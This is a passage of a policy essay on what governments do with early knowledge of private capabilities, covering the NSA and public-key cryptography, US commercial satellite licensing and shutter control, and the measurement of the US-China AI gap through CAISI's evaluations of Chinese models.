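Williamson had his idea well before he wrote it up. The knapsack method, the only one GCHQ missed, turned out to be weak. GCHQ published its papers in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's first report. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

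### What the agencies did with their lead

Ellis's idea preceded Diffie and Hellman's main paper, *New Directions in Cryptography*, by nearly seven years. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, also knew of the secret work. According to NSA's declassified history of the period, the "cryptologic community" had discovered the RSA technique five years before Rivest's paper and still regarded it as secret. By Ellis's dates, the lead was about three and a half years for the RSA technique and seven for the general idea.

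The NSA had not adopted public-key encryption by 1981. Internal lectures from that year, which the Department of Defense has released with deletions, list the reasons. A sender could not decrypt a message to check it, one garbled character would ruin the whole text, and the arithmetic required complex equipment. An impostor could supply a false public key and pose as anyone. The lecturer also doubted that factoring was truly hard, since few people had had much reason to work on it. The agency was "not yet prepared to accept [public-key cryptography] as a wave of the future".

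These objections made sense for an organisation that served soldiers and diplomats with a courier service, but were less relevant to a bank or a shop that needed to deal with strangers. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed both Hellman and Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director from July 1977, reports that Inman learned only from visits to California that researchers were trying to secure commercial computers, a problem the agency had not yet noticed. So the agencies knew the mathematics but misjudged its use, which is closer to Langan Riekhof and Lin's category of novel applications than to a secret breakthrough by a rival.

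The NSA had also missed a chance to anticipate the rediscovery. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, had shown it Rivest's grant application. According to NSA's history, the wording was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat" and returned it without comment. Better reviewers might have missed it too, since Rivest could hardly have described a method he had not yet invented. A government that reviews research plans will learn who is working on a subject, but it may learn nothing about what they will find.

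Handel's advice to assume that the enemy knows as much as oneself would have helped the agencies. Three of their own mathematicians had solved the problem, Ellis within minutes, so they had good reason to expect that somebody else would. But Inman didn't set up the two groups to work out what to do about public cryptography until the autumn of 1977, when the methods were already in print.

### The case for secrecy

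The agency's worries had a serious basis. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a study for the National Academies, lists three: foreign governments might adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, they might learn that their existing ciphers were weak, and published research might expose weaknesses in American codes. In the 1981 lectures, the main danger is that foreign targets would learn from published research, while harm to American codes is possible but less likely.

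*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) credits codebreaking with a decisive advantage at the Battle of Midway in 1942 and with revealing Soviet negotiating positions in the arms talks of 1972. Pierce opposed the government's use of export law against researchers, so the article is not a defence of the NSA. The United States was also slow to replace its own cipher equipment. Some machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes meant to last until 2030. If a paper exposed a flaw in such equipment, an enemy could learn of it long before the equipment was replaced.

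But the agency also had reasons to want strong encryption in private hands. It had discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American telephone calls on a large scale, including those of defence contractors. According to the 1981 lectures, most military and almost all other government voice traffic was still unprotected, and some in the agency thought that cheap commercial equipment would bring a net gain even if it was less secure than the agency's own.

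The NSA had already tried to serve both interests with the Data Encryption Standard, a conventional cipher for government and business that the National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977. The agency gave IBM researcher Walter Tuchman a security clearance and worked with the company on the design before publication. It helped strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. It also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 256 times fewer keys to try than with a 64-bit key. Early access to IBM's work thus allowed the agency to strengthen the cipher against some attacks while weakening it against another. Hellman did not know about the negotiation, but he suspected something of the kind and campaigned against the short key. Inman publicly called the charge that the NSA had tampered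 with the standard to weaken it "totally false", which Corrigan-Gibbs considers misleading at best.

### From threats to a voluntary scheme

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University, to warn that publishing papers on cryptography could break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. NSA's history supports that finding but adds that Meyer had been promoting the idea inside the agency, which was considering it along with several others.

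Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. He explained that he had earlier tried to avoid conflict with the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to stay away from. The lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. He recommended that Hellman present the papers of his two students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, because the university could defend a professor more easily. On 10 October the students stood on the stage while Hellman spoke. Nobody was prosecuted. By then it was too late to keep RSA secret, because *Scientific American* had described it in August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

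The government then imposed secrecy orders on inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told him he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. It gave no justification and did not say how long the order would last. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they had hoped to sell. After protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and theirs in October.

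Inman's senior staff gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He tried Congress first. NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive work for up to five years, with prison terms for offenders, but the agency's history calls it "basically dead on arrival." The Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research. In May 1978, the Justice Department advised in an internal memo that using the export rules to block publication of private cryptography research was unconstitutional.

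The remaining option was persuasion. At Berkeley, Inman spent an hour in what he called a "dialogue of the deaf" with hostile professors, until the vice chancellor asked them to suppose Inman was telling the truth and say how they would deal with the problem. The discussion then turned to possible compromises. Early in 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director, arguing that uncontrolled publication carried serious dangers and asking for talks with academics.

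The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then convened a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes or delay, and would explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

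Meanwhile, the NSA was trying to influence research through funding. In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that open publication of the work Adleman and Rivest proposed would do serious harm, and suggested that the two researchers talk to the NSA about support instead. Adleman feared that his results would be classified, and took an NSF grant that required him to hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest, and his grant was delayed until September 1981 while the two sides negotiated new wording.

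### What became of the review

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers reviewed by 1982. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The NSA's history records very few requests for changes, most of them easy to make. In one case the agency helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir.

Pierce nevertheless judged the scheme a failure, and repeated the writer James Bamford's remark that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The count of reviewed papers seems too high for that, since the whole field published fewer than 100 a year. But the count overstates the change in researchers' behaviour if it includes papers from MIT, which already routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA. The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography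 had multiplied.

The NSA complained that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through because journals and the agency received manuscripts at the same time. But the most important papers had come out in 1976 and 1977, before there was any review. Voluntary review seems to have worked tolerably well for a small field in which the agency was technically competent and had little to object to. Wallerstein doubted that the same conditions held in other sciences.

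### What publication cost and what it made possible

Inman later said the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. Foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods slowly, so less traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected. His testimony deserves some weight because it counts against his earlier position, but the records that could confirm it are secret.

The benefits are easier to see. Public-key methods underlie most security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The NSA also used RSA to exchange keys in the STU-III, a secure telephone. By the late 1990s the agency supported looser export rules for encryption, and according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), its defensive branch had begun working quietly to make domestic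 communications safer.

Businesses would probably have waited much longer for public-key cryptography if researchers at Stanford and MIT had kept their work secret, since GCHQ published nothing until 1997. The agencies used their early knowledge mainly to keep an advantage, and after 1976 the NSA spent several years trying to limit what others could publish. When a government learns early of a private company's discovery, what it does with the knowledge depends heavily on which officials hear of it. Those who read foreign messages have reason to keep a weakness secret, while those who protect domestic systems have reason to fix it. This conflict returned in December 2026 with a report that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause research on cryptography.

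Hellman came to regret how he had behaved in the dispute, because he had listened to his ego instead of trying to understand both sides. Inman changed his mind about the policy. After design data for the F-35 fighter was stolen, he said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could provide systems to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's.

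## Commercial satellite imagery and its licences, 1984–2026

A company that wants to photograph the Earth from orbit must describe its satellite in detail to the American government to get a licence, whereas the cryptographers at Stanford and MIT did not have to tell the government what they were working on. The company often applies years before launch, and the licensing officials consult the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Few arrangements give a state earlier notice of a private capability, and this one has run for more than three decades, so there is a long record of what officials did with the notice.

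### From spy satellites to web maps

The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from space in 1960 and kept the pictures secret. It did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, until 1992. In 1972 the government began selling pictures from Landsat, a civilian programme. These showed fields and coastlines, but nothing as small as a house.

Congress tried to turn Landsat into a business with the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984, which also let the Commerce Department license private satellites, but no company had one in orbit by 1992. France launched its SPOT satellite in 1986 and became the first to sell images on the open market with a resolution of ten metres, meaning that each dot in the picture covers a patch of ground about ten metres wide. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 replaced the 1984 law, returned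 Landsat to the government and created the licensing system still in force. It also helped the United States meet its obligation under the Outer Space Treaty to authorize and supervise what its companies do in space.

Companies then applied to sell much sharper images, and applications piled up while agencies argued. President Clinton broke the deadlock in March 1994 by signing Presidential Decision Directive 23. He was persuaded by a memo from Samuel Berger, his deputy national security adviser, which is included in the White House's declassified file *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). Berger wrote that the American lead was eroding as other countries built satellites, and that the market could be worth $5 billion to $15 billion a year by the turn of the century. Under the directive, officials would look favourably on any system whose performance foreign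 suppliers already offered or planned to offer. In return, a company had to keep a year's record of what its satellites had been told to photograph, ask before changing their design, and limit collection or sales when national security required it. The government's power to require these limits became known as shutter control.

Lockheed received a licence for a one-metre satellite the following month. Space Imaging, which it set up with partners, launched the satellite, IKONOS, in September 1999. Its customers could count the aircraft on a runway, which only a few governments could have done from space ten years earlier. In April 2003, the Bush administration replaced Clinton's directive with the *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003), which also covered the government's own use of commercial images. From 2005, Google Maps and Google Earth let anyone with an internet connection view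 such images for free, although most were months or years old.

### What an applicant tells the state

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, handles the applications. The procedure, as eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sets it out in the online code of federal regulations, runs as follows:

1. The company names its owners and describes the satellite: the type of sensor, the finest resolution it can achieve (with the calculation), the area it can photograph per minute, its orbit, its ground stations and the expected quarter of launch.
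2. Commerce has seven days to decide whether the application is complete and another seven to place the satellite in one of three tiers.
3. The Departments of Defense, State and the Interior review the application, with advice from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.
4. Commerce grants or refuses the licence within 60 days. Agencies that disagree can take the dispute up through three committees to their secretaries and finally to the president.
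5. The licensed company reports each launch within a week, confirms its details every year and admits inspectors at 48 hours' notice. It needs approval before it changes anything in the licence.

Officials judge a satellite by its best technical performance. According to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the explanation published with the current rule, if the design allows one-metre images, a promise to sell only five-metre ones makes no difference. But officials can no longer refuse a licence because a satellite is too capable. They can refuse one only if they have specific, credible evidence that the company will break the rules.

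Only the secretary of defense or the secretary of state can impose shutter control, and neither may delegate the decision. The limits should cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary, and officials must consider milder measures, such as delaying images or reducing their quality, before an outright ban. The Commerce Department passes the order to the companies immediately. If the commerce secretary objects, the matter can go to the president, but the order stays in force in the meantime. A separate standing rule bars American companies from distributing images of Israel that are sharper than those the Commerce Department finds on sale elsewhere.

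### Limits that expire

For most of the licensing system's history, the government responded to worrying capabilities by writing permanent restrictions into licences. NOAA believes this worked at first, because American companies were often the only source of such images. By 2020, more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites. American companies could not sell radar images, which show the ground through cloud and darkness, at a resolution finer than 0.5 metres. Some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres, so the restriction hurt American firms while hiding very little. NOAA concedes that such rules may have encouraged foreign competition by driving some operators to set up abroad.

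The 2020 rule therefore ties restrictions to what customers can already buy:

| Tier | Who already supplies equivalent images | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, usually a foreign supplier | The legal minimum, without shutter control |
| 2 | Only US-licensed operators | Shutter control |
| 3 | Nobody | Shutter control and, if Defense or State asks, temporary limits on the new capability |

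A satellite moves to a lower tier as soon as a rival catches up, and it does not move back up if the rival later goes out of business.

The temporary limits in Tier 3 are the part of the licensing system that most closely resembles the argument for early knowledge. They give the government time to protect itself from a new kind of image before foreign operators can produce one. They last a year, can be extended twice by a year each time, and continue beyond that only if the secretary of defense or state personally requests it. Without such a request, they can postpone hostile use by up to three years, which gives defenders more lead time to work out what to hide and how. The delay ends once a foreign company sells the same kind of image.

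Breaking Defense reported that the first such limits expired on 19 July 2023. NOAA removed 39 of them, including every temporary condition on satellites using X-band radar, and opened all but 1% of the Earth's surface to certain kinds of imaging. They expired almost three years after the rule took effect, so the Pentagon had used nearly all the time available without a special request from a secretary. The public record does not show whether the armed forces spent that time learning to conceal things.

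The earlier history suggests that notice alone had not led the government to change its own operations. Officials had known about the satellites for years before launch, and had used that knowledge mainly to restrict what the companies could sell. According to NOAA, the old regulations put the burden of protecting national security on the companies, and one stated purpose of the new rule was to give the government an incentive to change its operations.

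### Buying, cutting off and asking

When American bombing of Afghanistan began in October 2001, the IKONOS satellite was the obvious source of sharp commercial images. The US government had the legal power to restrict its imaging, but chose to buy the pictures. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which made maps for the armed forces, paid the satellite's operator, Space Imaging, about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its images of Afghanistan and the surrounding area. The arrangement lasted about two months, and was cheap because there was only one supplier worth paying. Critics called it chequebook shutter control, because it kept the images from newspapers and aid agencies as well as from the enemy, without a government order that anyone could challenge in court.

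In March 2025 the government restricted images it had already bought. After President Trump paused intelligence support for Ukraine, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the successor to the mapping agency, suspended Ukrainian accounts on a portal through which it shares commercial images with more than 55 partner countries. DW (2025) reported in a headline that the satellite company Maxar had blocked Ukraine's access. Maxar (2025) replied that Ukraine was not a direct customer and that another customer had changed its policy on sharing intelligence. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) cites industry sources who said that Ukraine could still buy from the companies, and that the government had never used shutter control to block sales abroad. Users began to regain access on 12 March, a day after talks between the two governments,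 according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). The episode shows how much control a government gets by being the buyer, though it had nothing to do with learning of a capability early.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 led to much wider limits. Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, first delayed its pictures of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days (The American Bazaar, 2026). On 4 April it emailed customers that it would indefinitely withhold images taken since 9 March, because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil, 2026, for Reuters). The request was that companies "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold" (Columbia Journalism Review). Vantor, formerly Maxar's imagery business, had imposed limits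 earlier and attributed them to its own policies.

A formal order would have bound only satellites in Tiers 2 and 3, while a request could reach every company. The companies had a strong reason to agree. The American government is their largest customer, as the analyst Ollie Ballinger points out in an opinion article summarized in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The United States also approached the European Union, whose Copernicus programme normally publishes its images free within hours. EU foreign ministers agreed on 13 July to hold back images of parts of the Middle East for 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the Commission's statement.

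Officials feared that Iran was choosing targets from commercial satellite pictures. The fear was reasonable, and delaying the release of pictures does help somewhat. A two-week-old picture is of little use for aiming at a parked aircraft, though it is still good enough for aiming at a hangar. But Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places once American companies stopped. Iran plainly had some source of pictures, as *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) shows. It describes how *Washington Post* reporters located 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and checked 109 of them against Copernicus data. The reporters found that at least 228 buildings and items of equipment had been damaged across 15 American military sites.

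The restrictions therefore seem to have kept more information from journalists and aid workers than from Iran. The administration also had a political reason to want fewer commercial images, because those from earlier in the war had shown more damage to American bases than it had acknowledged. The Pentagon and the NRO declined to answer questions about the requests. By early July, Planet was restoring some access, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

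The government had known for more than thirty years that private companies would sell such pictures, but it could do little with that notice to protect a large air base, which it can neither hide nor move. Some defences can never be completed, so they have no response time to compare with the lead time. The remaining options are to control the supply of pictures, harden the buildings or put fewer people in them.

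### Resolution by design, ability by testing

A licensing office can know what a satellite will do because the answer follows from the design. The width of ground covered by one dot in the picture equals the satellite's altitude, multiplied by the width of one light detector in the camera, divided by the camera's focal length. IKONOS flew at 681 kilometres with detectors 12 micrometres wide and a focal length of 10 metres:

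681,000 m × 0.000012 m ÷ 10 m ≈ 0.82 m

An official could check that figure years before anyone built the camera. No comparable calculation predicts what an AI model can do from its size or the computing power used to train it. Developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will get at predicting text, but not whether it will be able to break into a hospital's network. A licence application filed before training could state the model's design and budget but not its abilities. Someone has to find those by testing, and as the OpenAI paper on international security points out, a test with too little computing power can miss them. NOAA's practice of judging a system by its best technical performance would be hard to apply to a model, since testers know only the best performance they have got out of it so far.

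Even for satellites, the design was not quite enough. The one-year period for a Tier 3 limit starts only when officials have real images from which to evaluate the system. The licence also gives officials early notice of the camera but very little of what people will do with the images. A company's tier depends only on the images as they come from the satellite, with basic corrections, so a company can't end up in Tier 3 because its customers might combine them with other data and learn something new.

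Another advantage for American officials was that the state had satellite imaging before companies did, which is not the case with frontier AI. When Lockheed applied to sell one-metre images, the intelligence agencies had studied reconnaissance photographs for decades and knew what such images would reveal. Officials who read a company's report on a frontier model usually have nothing better of their own to compare it with.

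How much control a company keeps after release depends on how it provides its product. A satellite operator can stop photographing Iran, and a company that runs its model as an online service can cut off a customer or block a kind of request. But a company can't recall model weights it has published, just as Planet can't recall a picture it has already sold.

Foreign competition greatly reduced the government's control over satellite images, but the government still knew most of what foreign satellites could do. Launches are hard to hide, and companies advertise their resolution to attract customers. NOAA counted more than 250 foreign systems that had begun operating or were in planning since 2006, excluding any that were not public knowledge. The licensing tiers also encourage American companies to report on their rivals, because an applicant who proves that a foreign firm sells similar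 images faces fewer restrictions. The United States has disclaimed any such licensing for AI, and a licence would in any case reach only developers under its jurisdiction. A foreign laboratory can train a model without an observable event like a launch, and need not advertise it until the day of release.

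## DeepSeek R1 and the measurement of foreign AI progress

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, released R1, an AI model that reasons step by step before it answers. Anyone could download the weights. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on several tests, and that the company had spent far less on development than the leading American laboratories. Within days DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an early 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

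American companies already had the ability that R1 demonstrated, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Officials had misjudged how close a Chinese company was to having it too, and how little computing power it needed. A government that makes this mistake doesn't know how far ahead its own country is, and learning about domestic models early is part of the remedy.

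### What officials could have seen

DeepSeek had hidden very little. In February 2024 it published the training method that R1 would use, and in November it let the public try a preview of the model. The Cipher Brief lists other signs. Chinese media had been publishing glowing profiles of the company since 2023, and the American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

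Some of these clues seem significant only in hindsight, such as a large new office, which plenty of Chinese start-ups had. The published method and the preview were much better evidence, because an analyst could have tested the preview two months before the shock.

Langan Riekhof and Lin give two reasons why policymakers missed DeepSeek's progress. Officials seldom talked to the researchers who followed Chinese work, and China specialists had not imagined that Chinese engineers might take a different approach. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and observers assumed that better AI always needs better chips. DeepSeek's engineers instead tailored their software closely to the chips they had. The technique was decades old, but it had gone out of fashion while computing power kept getting cheaper.

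Langan Riekhof and Lin think most AI researchers were not surprised by R1, while The Cipher Brief says many of the country's leading AI developers were. If The Cipher Brief is right, talking to industry more often would have helped less than Langan Riekhof and Lin suppose. They also recommend an exercise in which scientists take the rival's place and work under its constraints. That might have helped more, since scientists told to match o1 with second-rate chips would probably have started by improving the software.

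The Cipher Brief recommends that intelligence agencies gather more information on foreign technology companies and produce regular net assessments of the most important technologies. A net assessment compares a country's strengths with a rival's over time and considers how each would respond to the other.

### Andrew Marshall's office

The Pentagon had an office for this work, the Office of Net Assessment. Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, the secretaries of state and defense, agreed to set it up in 1973, as Andrew Krepinevich recounts in an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). Andrew Marshall, the office's first director, ran it until 2015. The office gave the defense secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including the current balance and its trends, each side's advantages, and the problems and opportunities likely to follow.

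Counting the bombers on each side is little help in deciding whether to buy another. Marshall also considered how the Soviet Union would respond, and argued that American bombers would push Moscow into spending heavily on air defences along its enormous border. Such an argument requires good information about one's own forces, including those still in development, as well as the enemy's.

On 13 March 2025, less than eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. His memo reassigned the staff and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The decision seems to have had nothing to do with AI. Republicans had complained that the office worked on projects unrelated to its mission, and Fox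 News quoted Senator Chuck Grassley praising a saving of more than $20 million a year. Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reports that the Pentagon promised to rebuild the office. Hegseth wanted a plan for a replacement within 30 days, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025).

It is unclear whether the office was later restored. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, reports that it was, on a smaller budget, but the Department of Defense's (2026) historical list of officials puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". These could both be correct if the office came back without its director's post. In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, Yang (2025) feared that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and weaken its analysis of China.

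### The gap formula

American agencies may know a Chinese model better than an American one. The leading Chinese developers usually publish their weights, so a government can download a model and test it on its own computers for as long as it likes. It needs the company's cooperation to do the same with an unreleased American model. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence analysts must also clear onerous bureaucratic hurdles before contacting American firms, because their agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. Those rules protect Americans from surveillance by their own intelligence agencies, so there is a case for keeping them. But they leave analysts who write about China poorly informed about the American models they need for comparison.

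A simple formula shows why this matters. The public gap is the number of months by which the best released Chinese model trails the best released American one. Each country may also have an unreleased model that is some months ahead of anything it has released, which gives it a hidden lead:

true gap = public gap + hidden US lead − hidden Chinese lead

Suppose, for illustration, that the public gap is 7 months, the hidden US lead is 2 months and the hidden Chinese lead is 1 month. The true gap is then 8 months. If the hidden US lead could be anything from 1 to 6 months, the true gap could be anything from 7 to 12. If the hidden Chinese lead is uncertain too, say from 0 to 4 months, the range widens to between 4 and 13. Narrowing the Chinese part of that range requires espionage, but the US government can narrow the American part by asking a few companies in California.

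The formula also shows that learning of an ability early gives defenders extra time to prepare, equal to the hidden US lead. The true gap is roughly the time between an ability appearing in an American laboratory and the same ability appearing in a Chinese one. In the first example, a government that learns of the ability immediately has 8 months to prepare for a Chinese version, while one that learns of it when the American company releases the model has 6. With a hidden lead of 6 months, learning immediately would give 12 months and learning at release would still give 6.

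This assumes that China's progress does not depend on what American companies release, which is doubtful. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. They can't distil a model they can't query, so keeping a model private may lengthen the American lead as well as hide it.

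### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, published five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the comparison column, the GPT models are OpenAI's, and Opus and Mythos are Anthropic's.

| Chinese model | Report | US models in the comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
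| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Level with a US model from six months earlier |
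| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Leading US cyber models | Cyber skills well below theirs, but above GLM-5.2's |

CAISI's first evaluation appeared more than eight months after R1. It ran the models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, but compared R1 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That comparison could not show how far behind R1 had been in January, when the answer mattered most. Later reports came faster. CAISI took 36 days to publish on Kimi K2 Thinking, 22 on GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, only seven on Kimi K3, although that report was preliminary and covered only cyber skills. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report on Chinese AI, recommends publishing a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release.

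CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. On the scale CAISI uses for ability, each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds on any given task. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

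DeepSeek's own results put V4 roughly level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. On a public software benchmark, V4 solved 74% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. A developer can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, but not on private ones. PortBench may also be harder.

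CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in how DeepSeek compares with American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the first report by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The testers do take precautions. For V4, they chose the benchmarks before seeing results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that they were running the model properly.

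CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. But the gap looks larger on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible steps, the best publicly released American model 41%, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, 57%. A comparison limited to released models would have missed much of the American lead on this test.

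Averages can also understate the danger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and a real attacker could keep trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

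### Seven months or 3%?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Red Lines* puts the gap at three to 12 months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

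Other sources give percentages that sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

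The same two models can appear a few per cent or several months apart, depending on the tests used. DeepSeek V4 averaged about 96% and GPT-5.5 about 98% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which were too easy to show much difference between them. On CAISI's test of hacking puzzles, they scored 32% and 71%, respectively. Averaging many easy tests will therefore make China appear to have caught up.

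Measuring the gap in months also has problems. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst can count from the American model with the next higher score, which gives a shorter gap, or from the one with the next lower score, which gives a longer gap. A third option is to fit smooth lines to both countries' results.

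Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models show how much this can matter. Anyone can download the weights of these models, and the best of them are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months, or eight points on its index. But it also calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace a gain of eight points takes nearly seven months.

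In June 2026, officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Chinese and Japanese models were catching up faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated, which helped explain an urgent joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The article doesn't give the agencies' earlier forecasts, so the size of their error is unknown. The Japanese example was a system launched by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which claimed that it could reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos. The system switches between publicly available models, including American ones, so treating it as Japan catching up with the United States would credit some American work to both countries.

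### Counting chips from space

Computing power is harder to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The estimate is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) explains how such an estimate works. Analysts count the cooling equipment on each building, infer how much electricity the computers inside can use, and combine that with company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. Coloured smears on the fans in an image show that they are turning. The site had an estimated equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026, and is projected to have 141,000 by early 2028.

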